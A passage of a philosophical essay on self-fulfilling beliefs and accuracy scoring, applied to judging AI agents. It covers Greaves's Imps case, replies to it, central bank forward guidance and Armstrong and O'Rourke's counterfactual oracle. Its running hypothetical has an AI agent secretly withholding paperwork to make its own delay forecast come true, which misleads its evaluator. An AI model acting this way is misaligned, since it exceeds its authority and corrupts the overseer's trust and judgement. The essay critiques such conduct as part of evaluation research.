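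The two rules give different answers when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Konek and Levinstein describe a man who wakes up on a roof with a rifle and no memory, while government snipers take aim at a despot below. Firing would raise the chance of the despot's death. But it would also suggest that the man is a bungling assassin whose plot the despot's guards have already discovered, which makes the despot's survival more likely. In Imps, Emily's belief causes the children to come out and she knows it, so she should take the bribe under either rule.

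### Judging the belief and judging the act

Konek and Levinstein reject premise 3 as an account of rational belief. They distinguish having a belief from the act of forming it, and judge the act by whether it changes the world for the better and the belief by whether it fits the world. They say that if God falsely believes there is light, the belief has no epistemic value until it is true, even if it causes the light.

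The idea of direction of fit comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he should change what is in his basket to match the list. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her record, and she should change it to match the basket. She could also make her record correct by swapping the margarine for butter, but that wouldn't be good detective work.

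They use the causal rule for acts. They judge a belief state by the believer's best estimate of how well it fits the world as it is, ignoring any effects of adopting it. A person is epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to prefer another state to her own.

In Imps, an Emily who has taken the bribe has excellent evidence that all eleven children are outside. She is irrational because she ought to think that believing in all eleven would be more accurate than what she believes now. She couldn't have reached that more accurate state without losing the bribe, but this matters only when judging the act of taking it. An Emily who believes her eyes has no reason to think another state would be more accurate than her own. By the same test, only a credence of 0.5 is rational in Promotion, while any credence is rational in Leap.

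This gives the intuitive answer in Imps, but only with an added principle. A believer who has convinced herself of a falsehood can't use her own beliefs to estimate her accuracy, because they imply that she is accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to defer to the chances she knows. They concede that this principle isn't fully general, since in some cases a believer gains accuracy by being wrong about the chances themselves.

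The more serious objection is that their rule sometimes requires people to give up accuracy, which is odd if the rules are meant to promote accuracy. They reply that the rules are a means to accuracy "in the right way". Suppose you want to give your partner a present she wants. You could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want them. That would probably match the present to her desires better than paying attention to what she likes, but it is not what we mean by choosing a good present.

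Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, doubts that we can ignore a belief's effects just because they are no part of what makes it good. Suppose a car dealer is choosing between a used car and a new one with the same market price. He values a car only for its price, however it came to have that price, but he should still consider that the new car will lose value as soon as he buys it. Likewise, a person pursuing accurate beliefs has reason to consider a belief's effects.

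Marxen seems right about this. Konek and Levinstein show that judging a belief and judging the act of adopting it are different tasks, but that distinction alone doesn't explain why someone who wants accuracy should care only about the first. They also need the claim that accuracy counts only when the belief has been fitted to the world. That claim is plausible, but anyone who makes it has given up the idea that closeness to the truth is all that matters, and the accuracy criterion depends on that idea.

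### Counting everything Emily believes

Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply to the case in *Accuracy and the Imps*. They accept that a whole set of beliefs should get a single score, but they think Greaves leaves most of Emily's beliefs out of that score.

On the eleven propositions about individual children, Emily's average loss is 10/44, or about 0.23, if she is honest and 1/11, or about 0.09, if she takes the bribe. But anyone with views about these propositions also has views about every combination of them, such as the claim that the visible child is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily is honest, she gives this claim a probability of 0.5, which is its true chance, but if she takes the bribe, she gives it 0 even though it is certain to be true.

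There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outside. The bribed Emily is certain of one of them (ten out, the visible one missing) when another is true (all eleven out). She is completely wrong about every proposition that holds in exactly one of these two situations, which is half of all the propositions one can form about the children. Her average loss over all propositions is therefore 0.5, the worst possible score for anyone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability. The honest Emily's is just under 0.25. Adding more children to the summerhouse doesn't change which Emily scores better, because the honest Emily's loss never goes above 0.25.

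Joyce and Weatherson prove that the result holds for a wide class of scoring rules besides the Brier loss. No bribe is large enough if it requires someone who gives the truth some probability to become certain of a fully specific falsehood.

Suppose a forecaster rightly gives one event a 0.9 chance and an unrelated event a 0.5 chance. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the second event will become certain, and she can then be certain of it. Her average expected loss over every combination of the two events falls from about 0.15 to 0.05. Measuring accuracy over all the combinations therefore still favors the change to 0.91, and Joyce and Weatherson don't claim otherwise. They question whether a theory that values accuracy has to care about what beliefs cause. The rule they want to defend concerns beliefs that *constitute* being accurate now, not beliefs that will cause accuracy.

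Berker would block every such bribe by rejecting premise 2. He thinks that when we judge a belief in one proposition, its benefits for beliefs in other propositions are irrelevant. Joyce and Weatherson object that this would rule out too much. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 0.4 chance and no rain a 0.4 chance. Moving both to 0.5 is certain to reduce his average loss from 0.26 to 0.25, but makes one of the two beliefs less accurate. If he may never accept such an exchange, he can keep his incoherent forecast.

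### What happens to the other rules of belief

Accuracy-first epistemologists hoped to use accuracy to explain two familiar rules. The first is that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The second, conditionalisation, is that a person who learns something should adopt the beliefs she already held on the supposition that it was true. Caie argues that the explanation of the first rule fails when beliefs can affect the facts, and Carr argues that the explanation of the second fails too.

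In a variant of Promotion from Konek and Levinstein, which is close to a case of Caie's, Alice can be more accurate if her beliefs break the laws of probability. Her boss is certain to promote her if her belief that she will get the promotion is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise. If her beliefs in promotion and no promotion must add up to 1, the best she can do is about 0.5 for each, with a total loss of 0.5. But if she gives promotion 0.5 and no promotion 1, she doesn't get the promotion and her total loss is only 0.25. Caie concludes that it can be rational to have beliefs that break the laws of probability.

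Konek and Levinstein say instead that Alice can't be rational, whatever she believes. If her confidence that she'll be promoted is below one half, she ought to be certain that she will be, and otherwise she ought to be certain that she won't. They see nothing wrong with a theory that allows this, since they think people can be unlucky enough to face such situations. Alice is in the same position as a forecaster whose evaluator makes repairs whenever the predicted risk reaches one half.

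Carr draws a different conclusion from a case much like Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will manage it. Before the lesson, your confidence that you would manage it, conditional on the teacher's claim, was 0.5, so conditionalisation requires your confidence to be 0.5 now. That gives an expected loss of 0.25, while certainty either way gives zero. Greaves accepts that only certainty is rational in such a case, but Carr thinks this is a mistake.

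How, then, did earlier authors prove that conditionalisation always maximises expected accuracy? Carr's answer is that the quantity in their proofs isn't expected accuracy in the usual sense. They scored each set of beliefs against possible worlds whose probabilities didn't depend on whether anyone adopted it. She calls rules of this kind "nonconsequentialist", and she leaves their defenders with a choice:

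- If they use the ordinary rules of decision theory, belief really does aim at accuracy, but they lose conditionalisation and the laws of probability.
- If they use the nonconsequentialist rules, they keep both but can no longer say that rational belief is a matter of aiming at the truth.

Carr prefers the nonconsequentialist rules but admits that nobody has yet explained why anyone should follow them. Konek and Levinstein try to explain this by appealing to direction of fit. Whether or not they succeed, Carr's point rules out one defence of the accuracy criterion, that accuracy must be a good test of influence because philosophers have proved that rational people maximise it. The proofs hold the world fixed, so they don't support giving credit for accuracy that comes from changing it.

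### Everyday self-fulfilling beliefs

Marxen's cases are more ordinary than Imps, which is so strange that one might distrust any intuition about it. In one, a student called Sony has to take a mathematics course that requires unpleasant preparation. He will be fine if he prepares and do badly if he doesn't. He will prepare unless he becomes very pessimistic, and judging by his history, he has an even chance of avoiding that. It is therefore sensible for him to have a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly, which gives an expected loss of 0.25. But if he were certain of doing badly, he would skip the preparation. Suppose that this makes a bad result 95% likely. His expected loss would then be only 0.05, so by premises 3 and 4 he ought to be certain that he will do badly.

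In Leap, Bob has no evidence for one belief over another, so an odd verdict is easier to accept. Sony's evidence clearly supports 0.5. He also gives up nothing in exchange, because the belief that defies his evidence is the one that becomes accurate. This is why Marxen thinks that solutions to Imps don't carry over:

- Joyce and Weatherson add in Emily's other beliefs to show that the bribe costs more than it seems to. With Sony, the other beliefs make matters worse. Once he is certain of failing, he can also be certain that his average will suffer and his parents will be upset, and those beliefs will probably come true as well.
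- Richard Pettigrew suggests that "follow your evidence" is a rule of thumb that fails only in freak cases such as Imps. But cases like Sony's are everywhere. If you were certain that you would never use your new toothbrush again, you would throw it away, and you would be right.
- Joyce proposed in 2018 that one set of beliefs can show another to be irrational only if it would still look best to someone who had adopted it. Emily's bribed beliefs fail this test, since she would at once see reason to believe in the child in front of her. Sony's pessimism passes, because once he has it, failure really is likely.

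Joyce's test is close to performative stability and has the same weakness. It rules out beliefs that conflict with the world they produce, but not beliefs that have made the world agree with them. Konek and Levinstein's own rule does only slightly better here. It doesn't require Sony to be pessimistic, but if he has already become so, he should expect to fail, and they would have to call his pessimism rational.

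Marxen points out that the problem remains if the goal is fit with the evidence instead of accuracy. As soon as Sony becomes certain of failing, his evidence will support that belief too. Marxen thinks the trouble comes from treating rational belief as a way of achieving any goal at all.

Marxen also asks why a theory that values accuracy should count only present accuracy. In one example, Tamara, a physicist, learns from the police that her son has committed a terrible crime. If she believes it, she will be too distraught to write a grant proposal that would probably let her answer many of her research questions. By refusing to believe it, she would give up accuracy on one matter now for far more accuracy later. Joyce and Weatherson do not want to defend a theory that justifies such exchanges. An evaluator has a practical reason to agree with them. If an accuracy test counted later gains,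 an agent could justify hiding a failed experiment from her by arguing that she would otherwise cancel a research programme from which she would learn a lot.

### From the believer to the evaluator

Someone who accepts all of Greaves's premises and applies them to influence on other people has to approve of the agent's action in the supplier example, because that action lowers the evaluator's expected loss. Her expected loss would fall to zero if the agent made the delay certain and told her so.

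On Konek and Levinstein's account, the evaluator's belief deserves full credit for how well it fits the world, and it fits well. But the agent's influence is an act. Konek and Levinstein point out that any act can be judged by how much accuracy it produces, including building a particle collider or choosing a breakfast cereal. Such a judgement is practical and treats accuracy as the only thing anyone wants. People who apply the accuracy criterion to the agent's influence are making this kind of judgement. The evaluator also wants her delivery, however, and there is no reason for a practical judgement to ignore it.

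Their rule for judging states doesn't expose the sabotage either. It scores a belief against the judge's best estimate of how things are, regardless of what the belief would cause. If the agent has already decided to hold back the paperwork, its best estimate of the chance of a delay is 0.95, so the evaluator's belief of 0.9 scores well. The warning would count as misleading only if it were scored against a world in which the agent doesn't interfere, and the idea of direction of fit gives no reason to choose that world.

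Joyce and Weatherson's reply is more helpful. Suppose we score the evaluator on every proposition she could form about whether there is a delay and whether the agent interferes. She is certain throughout that the agent doesn't interfere. At the start she is right, and her average expected loss is 0.085. After the sabotage she is wrong, and the loss rises to 0.455, so the influence fails. In the report example, if she is right throughout about whether the agent does the work, her average loss falls from 0.085 to 0.025. The two examples scored the same when we counted only the delivery or the report, but their scores differ when we count all the propositions.

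The wider count separates the two cases only because the sabotage is secret. If the agent destroyed the paperwork and then told her so, she would be right about everything, and her average would be 0.025, the same as for the report. The wider count therefore penalises the concealment but not the damage. The result also depends on which propositions the tester thinks to include, and a tester who doesn't suspect interference may not include one about it.

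The evaluator's case also differs from the puzzles in more basic ways. Rules of rational belief apply to the person who holds the belief, and the evaluator did nothing wrong by believing a warning from an agent she had reason to trust. Emily, Bob and Sony all know how their beliefs affect the facts, so they can ask whether to exploit this, but the evaluator doesn't know that the question arises.

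Her belief doesn't cause its own truth either. The delay would happen even if she ignored the warning, because the agent's plan causes both the belief and the delay. The causal and evidential rules, which give the same result for Imps, can therefore give different results for her. Suppose she knew that she comes to believe 0.9 only when the agent has warned her, and that its warnings nearly always come true. Believing 0.9 would then look like a good way to be accurate under the evidential rule, but not under the causal rule, because adopting the belief unprompted wouldn't affect the paperwork. The two rules give the same result for the agent, because its actions do delay the delivery.

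The outage example is closer to the puzzles, since the evaluator's belief does change the facts. She believes the warning, has the system repaired, and so makes her belief false, much as Alice's confidence keeps her from being promoted. On Konek and Levinstein's account, she was right to have a credence of 0.9 in an outage when she heard the warning, and she would be irrational to keep that credence once she knows the repair worked. They would find no fault with the warning, although it fails the accuracy criterion.

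In the report example, the agent is predicting its own conduct. Carr notes that people typically believe they will do what they intend to do, and that on some views nobody can intend to do something without believing they will do it. The agent has the same kind of reason to say the report will be ready on Friday, because it has decided to write it. Nobody would ask it to base the forecast on what would happen if it did no work. But the supplier agent's warning also rests on that agent's own decision, so a rule about how beliefs should fit the facts can't approve the promise and condemn the warning.

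## When it is legitimate to make a belief true

The report agent and the supplier agent each say what will happen and then make it happen. The numbers are the same in both cases, so anyone who judges influence by accuracy alone has to accept this argument:

1. Influence is legitimate if it leaves the evaluator with a more accurate belief.
2. The supplier agent's influence left the evaluator with a more accurate belief about the delivery.
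3. So the supplier agent's influence was legitimate.

The conclusion is false, and it follows from the premises, so at least one of them must be false too.

It is better to give up premise 1 than premise 2. Someone could reject premise 2 by saying that accuracy counts only when a belief has come to fit the world, not when the world has come to fit the belief. But then the report agent would get no credit for its promise either. The evaluator's belief about the delivery is also accurate in a way that matters to her. If she tells her customers to expect a delay, they will be glad of the warning.

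### How a true prediction can be at fault

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, an article in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, gives a general reason to doubt premise 1. Critics usually object to the harm that self-fulfilling predictions do, and the article discusses what else is wrong with them.

On this definition, a prediction is self-fulfilling if someone treats it as credible, someone uses it, the use affects a system that is sensitive to it, and the predicted outcome comes about through that effect. A teacher can use a prediction that a pupil will succeed by setting her harder exercises, or merely by coming to expect more of her. If the harder exercises lead to the pupil's success, the prediction was self-fulfilling even if she would otherwise have succeeded by another route.

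The supplier example fits this definition only if the agent held back the paperwork to make its warning come true. The evaluator's belief in the warning didn't cause the delay, but the article allows the person who makes a prediction to also be the one who uses it, by deliberately bringing about the outcome. The example wouldn't fit if the agent had already planned the sabotage and was only announcing the result.

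The central fault the article identifies is a "process mistake", treating something as independent of one's own activities when they affect it. Its main example is the Oak School experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. They gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. In fact, they picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, these children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others. The proposed explanation is that the teachers' expectations changed how they treated the children. The researchers had led the teachers into the mistake of treating progress as something in the child that a test could detect.

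Process mistakes make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The person who made the prediction can say she was only predicting, and the person who used it can say he was only responding to what he expected. Nobody has an obvious reason to investigate, because the prediction came true.

The article recommends that people who make predictions coordinate with those who use them, and that someone be responsible for considering the system as a whole. Where there is time, it also recommends controlled studies in which some people don't use the predictions. It says there is no quick solution, and it criticises business advice to keep statisticians apart from the managers who act on their results. An AI agent that both predicts and acts removes that separation, but this doesn't help an evaluator who knows only about the predictions. In the supplier example, the agent leads the evaluator into the same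 mistake that the researchers led the teachers into.

### Four differences between the report and the sabotage

If accuracy can't separate the two cases, something else about them must. The table lists four candidates.

| Question | Report example | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have authority over the outcome? | Yes, the evaluator asked for the report | No |
| Did the evaluator know that the outcome depended on the agent? | Yes | No |
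| Did her grounds for the belief make it true? | Yes, she relied on the agent's plan to write the report | No, she thought the supplier was running late |
| Did the agent act in order to be proved right? | No, it acted because she wanted the report | Yes, let us assume |

Authority helps separate legitimate cases from sabotage, but an agent can also commit sabotage within its authority. The evaluator authorized the agent to produce the report by asking for it, while nobody authorized the supplier agent to decide whether the delivery would be late. But suppose she had given the supplier agent the power to postpone deliveries because the warehouse is sometimes full. The agent predicts a late delivery, finds plenty of room in the warehouse, and postpones the delivery anyway to make its prediction come true. She would still object, even though she gave it the power to postpone.

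A defender of this test can reply that people give authority for a purpose. A trustee who is allowed to sell a family's shares may not sell them to win a bet on the share price. Likewise, the agent was allowed to postpone deliveries so that it could manage the warehouse, not so that it could improve its record. I think this reply works, though it makes the test depend on purposes the evaluator may never have stated.

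Lack of authority also doesn't fully explain what the agent did wrong. An agent that held back the paperwork and said nothing would have exceeded its authority just as much. The warning is a further wrong because it blames the supplier for something the agent did.

The evaluator knows that there will be no report unless the agent writes one, but she doesn't know that the delivery depends on what the supplier agent does with a form. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* explains that people can deliberately make a prediction fulfil itself only while someone else doesn't realise what is going on. Once everyone knows that the "prediction" is a means of producing the outcome, it is really a step in a plan. When the agent says that the report will be ready on Friday, the evaluator understands this as a plan. She takes the supplier agent's statement for a prediction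 only because she doesn't know about the sabotage.

The evaluator's knowledge isn't enough to make this legitimate, though. If the agent announced that it would hold back the paperwork and then did so, she would know exactly how the outcome depended on it, but the delivery would still be late. Disclosure matters mainly because it gives her a chance to intervene. The announcement is more like a threat if she can't overrule the agent, but if she can and chooses not to, she has come close to authorising the delay.

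The evaluator needs to know that the agent's work on a shipment affects whether the goods arrive on time. Otherwise, she will mistake its forecast for a bystander's. She doesn't need to know every detail, so the agent may correct dozens of small errors on forms without telling her.

**Grounds.** The evaluator expects the report because the agent plans to write it, and the agent makes her belief true by carrying out that plan. She expects the delay because the supplier seems unreliable, but her belief is true because of a missing form. She is like someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. He has a true belief and a reason for it, but he doesn't know what time it is.

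Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe a similar defect in unemployment forecasts. If an employment office denies training to people with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed, the predictions will remain accurate, "but for the wrong reason".

A mismatch between the evaluator's grounds for a belief and the actual cause of its truth can be harmless. She might expect a report because she thinks the agent is reusing last year's, when it is writing a new one. The agent has done nothing wrong unless it encouraged her mistake. The agent's influence can also be illegitimate without a clear mismatch. Suppose she believes the agent's warning that a delivery will be late only because its warnings have always come true. They have come true because the agent keeps sabotaging deliveries, so its record is a good guide to whether the next one will be late.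 Comparing her grounds with the actual cause helps explain what is wrong with her belief, but it does not reliably show whether the agent's influence was legitimate.

**Motive.** The supplier agent acts to make its warning come true, but people who keep their word also act to make what they said true. Someone who said she would finish by Friday may work late on Thursday for that reason, and most people would think well of her.

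The two motives often lead to different behavior once the evaluator stops caring about the outcome. If she says she no longer needs a report that is still unfinished, an agent that was keeping a promise to her can stop, but one that wants to be proved right has a reason to carry on, because an unfinished report would count against its forecast. A developer could test for this by cancelling some tasks partway through and checking whether the agent finishes them more often when someone is scoring its forecasts.

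But influence can be illegitimate even when the agent has no wish to be proved right. An agent that holds back the paperwork to favour a rival supplier, and then sincerely forecasts a delay, misleads the evaluator just as badly.

The agent's authority and the evaluator's knowledge therefore seem to matter most. A reasonable proposal is that an agent may make an evaluator's belief true if the agent has the authority to bring about the outcome in that way and for that purpose, and if the evaluator understands roughly how the outcome depends on the agent. This proposal needs refining for some harder cases.

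### Promises and intentions

Keeping a promise is perhaps the clearest case of legitimately making a belief true. The agent promises to do something, the evaluator relies on the promise, and her reliance gives the agent a further reason to keep it. But a promise can't give the agent authority over other people's affairs. If an agent promised her that a delivery would be late, it would have no more right to delay the delivery by holding back the paperwork than if it had only predicted the delay.

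Keeping a promise in good faith can also conflict with making an accurate forecast. Suppose that on Thursday the agent finds errors in the figures and needs another week to correct them. To keep its forecast accurate, it would have to hand in a bad report on Friday. An agent that cared about why the evaluator wanted the report would tell her about the errors and ask for more time.

Statements of intention are harder. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. If someone asks why you will be in the library this afternoon, you normally give your reasons for going, not evidence that you will go. J. David Velleman went further in *Practical Reflection* (1989), arguing that an intention is itself a kind of belief, a self-fulfilling expectation that a person holds because she wants it to come true.

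If Velleman is right, every intention includes wanting one's expectation to come true, so this motive can't distinguish the sabotage from the report. The source of the agent's knowledge can't distinguish them either, since both agents predict from their own decisions.

The two agents express what they know differently. One says "The report will be ready on Friday", which plainly expresses an intention because the speaker will write the report. The other says "The supplier will miss the deadline", which sounds like a conclusion from evidence. If the second agent had said "I am going to delay this delivery", the evaluator would have recognized an intention and might have stopped the agent. This suggests that when agents know something because they have decided it, they should state it as a decision.

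### An encouraging prognosis

Doctors sometimes help patients recover by giving them hope. Suppose a patient correctly believes that she has a 0.5 chance of walking unaided within a year. If her surgeon tells her the chance is 0.7, she will do more of her exercises and the chance will rise to 0.7, which makes his forecast a fixed point.

She came to him for help, so he has the authority to encourage her, but it is less clear that she understands how the outcome depends on what he says. He could address this by telling her that patients like her have a 0.7 chance of recovering if they keep up their exercises. This is true and may be nearly as encouraging, and she would learn what her recovery depends on.

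Now suppose he tells her 0.9 instead, which raises her chance of recovery to 0.75. Her expected Brier loss was 0.25 before he spoke, and it falls to 0.21 whether he says 0.7 or 0.9. The honest forecast and the exaggeration therefore score equally on the accuracy criterion, and someone who cared only about her recovery would prefer the exaggeration.

But she will also base other decisions on the forecast's false figure, such as whether to give up a flat on the third floor. She could ask him in advance to be optimistic, which would give him permission to exaggerate, but she would then have good reason to discount whatever he said.

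The Oak School experiment also affected the children the researchers hadn't picked, who fell behind by comparison with the pupils who flourished. An agent that raises a manager's expectations of one employee could harm other employees in a similar way, and the manager's consent would not settle whether that was fair to them.

### Central banks that predict their own decisions

Central banks often make statements about interest rates that they themselves will set, a practice known as forward guidance. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, said that it expected exceptionally low rates until late 2014. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, distinguish two things that such a statement could mean:

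- Delphic guidance, which takes its name from the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast. The bank describes how it expects the economy to develop and what its usual policy would then be.
- Odyssean guidance is a commitment. The bank undertakes to depart from its usual policy in future, even though it will be tempted to go back on its word. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast for a similar reason.

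The Federal Reserve has authority over its rates, and investors know that the rates depend on it, but they could still misunderstand its statement about "late 2014". If the economy recovered early, a bank that had only made a forecast would raise rates, while a bank that had made a commitment would keep them low. One of the researchers regularly attended the committee's meetings, but the researchers still used public information to investigate what "late 2014" meant. Likewise, an evaluator who knows that an outcome depends on an agent also needs some idea of what the agent would do if circumstances changed.

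To find evidence of commitments, Campbell and colleagues isolated the part of changes in markets' interest rate expectations that changes in private economic forecasts could not explain. In data from 1996 to 2007, they found that the committee had signalled most departures from its usual policy at least three months ahead.

Such commitments may do some good. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) estimate that following the usual policy would have worked better than the bank's guidance in the first years after the crisis. But they find that from late 2011, the bank's commitments appear to have boosted economic activity and moved inflation closer to the target.

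Audiences can also mistake a commitment for a forecast. Granziera, Larsen and colleagues note that when a central bank discusses a possible outcome to signal that it would act, it sometimes reinforces people's expectations of that outcome instead. A bank that talks about inflation because it intends to fight it may therefore lead people to expect more inflation.

Central banking also gives a reason to take motive more seriously. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, rejects forward guidance except in a crisis. According to ECO's *A nova Fed de Warsh* (2026), a Portuguese news report, he told the Senate that people at the Fed are human too and hold on to their forecasts for longer than they should. In an earlier speech, covered in MNI's *Fed Must Guard Independence By Sticking To Mission*, he warned that policymakers who reveal a forecast "can become prisoners of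 their own words".

If he is right, the wish to be proved right can distort decisions even when the speaker has authority and hides nothing. The proposal above can account for this because it requires the agent to use its authority for the right purpose. A central bank controls interest rates to manage the economy, not to vindicate last year's forecast.

Saying nothing also has drawbacks. In AP's *Warsh's gamble* (2026), the market strategist George Pearkes says forward guidance has calmed markets and lowered borrowing costs. He thinks mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without it. Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* suggests a middle course, in which a central bank refuses to commit to a decision but explains what would justify one. An agent could do the same by telling the evaluator which facts would change its plan.

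### Legitimate warnings that make themselves false

These cases show that accuracy isn't sufficient for legitimacy, and the outage example shows that it isn't necessary. The agent's warning failed the accuracy criterion only because the evaluator acted on it, and that doesn't make the warning illegitimate. As Zezulka and Genin observe, when a forecast says that the risk is high, we usually hope that people's response will prove it wrong, and when it says that the risk is low, we hope that their response will help it come true.

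The repair did not make the warning false if the warning meant that the system would fail unless someone repaired it. Zezulka and Genin note that "high risk" can mean high risk unless you intervene, which they call the hortative reading, or high risk whatever you do, which they call the fatalistic one. The hortative reading makes the warning accurate, but it also changes what the criterion measures, from what actually happens to what would have happened without the repair.

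Requiring forecasts to match what actually happens could be dangerous. In another of their examples, based on a study from Pittsburgh, a model predicts a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care. If doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, they would send asthmatics home and put them in danger. Like the agent that forecasts a 0.46 chance of an outage, a forecaster who wanted to be accurate after the doctors responded would have to predict a middling risk, so that the patients got middling care and had middling results.

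It doesn't follow that an agent may say whatever leads to the best outcome. Zezulka and Genin imagine statisticians who want more unemployed women in Graz, Austria, to receive job training. Caseworkers there reserve places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, so the statisticians give more women a moderate score. This works until the caseworkers notice the shift, suspect that the scores are now too low, and start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men.

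Zezulka and Genin draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a speaker can use words to steer people in this way only while hiding it. Once people suspect it, they stop taking what the speaker says at face value and start acting strategically themselves. If an agent exaggerated the risk of an outage to get a system repaired, the evaluator might likewise ignore its next warning, even if that warning were true.

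### What hidden dependence costs the evaluator

The supplier agent's sabotage harms the evaluator beyond the one late delivery, because she will probably blame the supplier. Suppose that, without interference, this supplier is late 20% of the time and its main competitor 30%. If she switches to the competitor because of the delay, she will have more late deliveries in future. Her belief that the delivery would be late was accurate, but it led her to the wrong conclusion about which supplier to hire.

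She will also overrate the agent as a forecaster. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the agent has real insight into suppliers, in which case 90% of its warnings would come true. Otherwise it is guessing, and 20% would. By Bayes' theorem, each warning that comes true multiplies the odds that it has insight by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After three sabotaged deliveries, she will be 99% confident that it does. She may then ask it whether a new product will sell, which it can't control and may know nothing about.

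*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses three imaginary police captains to illustrate the problem. Each receives daily forecasts of where crime will be high, but a software bug has made them essentially random.

- Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. They record more crime there, so the forecasts seem to be right.
- Captain Rotation changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many. Recorded crime doesn't match the forecasts.
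- Captain Avoidance sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. They record less crime there, and the forecasts look wrong.

Unlike Rotation and Avoidance, Deployment has no reason to look for the fault. After each apparent success, she trusts the forecasts more and relies on them more, which produces more apparent successes. The article calls this a credibility feedback loop. If the data scientists also use her crime records to update their model, the error will spread to future forecasts.

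The evaluator in the supplier example is worse off than Deployment. Deployment could discover the problem by thinking about her own patrols, but the evaluator would have to find out what the agent did with the paperwork, and nothing about the late delivery gives her a reason to ask.

Openness would keep the evaluator from blaming the wrong cause, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence about the agent's forecasts. The article makes this point about doctors who withdraw life support from coma patients after a test indicates a poor outcome. Even if the doctors fully understand what their decision will lead to, they would make a process mistake if they later trusted the test more because no such patient had ever recovered. Similarly, an evaluator who openly authorises an agent to carry out its own predictions learns from its record that it can do what it says, but very little about how well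 it can predict events it doesn't control.

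## Measuring accuracy against a world the agent did not change

In the supplier example, the accuracy criterion fails because it compares the evaluator's belief with a delivery the agent has sabotaged. An obvious fix is to compare her belief with a baseline world, which is what would have happened if the agent hadn't intervened. In the three examples, this gives the same results as crediting only learning. The sabotage counts against the agent and the outage warning counts in its favor, but the honest promise of a report counts as misinformation, because the report would probably not have been ready without the agent's work.

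### What counts as not intervening

The baseline has to leave out the agent's words as well as its actions. If a tester imagines a world where the agent takes no physical action but still gives the outage warning, the evaluator still orders the repair, and the warning fails with a loss of 0.77.

Omissions are harder to handle. Suppose the agent's job includes sending the supplier's customs form, and the form goes out only if the agent sends it. An agent that wants a delay can leave the form unsent. If "not intervening" means doing nothing, the form stays unsent in the baseline world too. The chance of a delay there is 0.95, so the warning passes the accuracy check.

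A tester could instead use a baseline where the agent does its job and nothing else. The form then goes out and the warning fails the test, as it should. If warning the evaluator about outages is also part of the job, the baseline must leave out the warning and keep the rest. This baseline also gives the right result in the report example, because writing the report was the job. The chance of a finished report in the baseline world is now 0.95, and the promise lowers the evaluator's loss from 0.47 to 0.05. But the tester must first decide what the agent was supposed to do, and the accuracy criterion was attractive partly because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

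### Forecasts that earn a score only when nobody reads them

The baseline world is imaginary, so someone has to estimate what would have happened in it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, found a way to observe part of it. Their oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They assumed the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from confinement, and wanted to remove its incentive to give that answer.

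Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. Someone asks for a forecast of a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" takes place. Nobody sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle with a proper score.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.

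The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Everitt and colleagues represent this with a diagram that contains two copies of the world. People read the system's answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. The answer can still change the real world, but no path in the diagram leads from that change to the reward. In their share price example, the system would no longer gain by predicting a bankruptcy that its own forecast would cause.

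Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, investors and customers react, and each company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from erasures.

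The oracle's error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but not on the published ones. By the formula, publishing a forecast that was correct for the unread case raises the company's profit to 30% above that forecast. To be right after publication, the oracle would have had to predict 10.5 for the company in the example, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment illustrates the design but is not a hard test of it, because the network was too simple to search for ways to manipulate anyone.

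The design also depends on what people do after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is useful only if they would still test the treatment when the answer is erased. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. That would bring back the influence the design was meant to exclude.

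### Erasing an agent's actions

In the outage example, the counterfactual oracle gives the right answer. If nobody reads the warning, nobody repairs the system, so the best forecast is 0.9.

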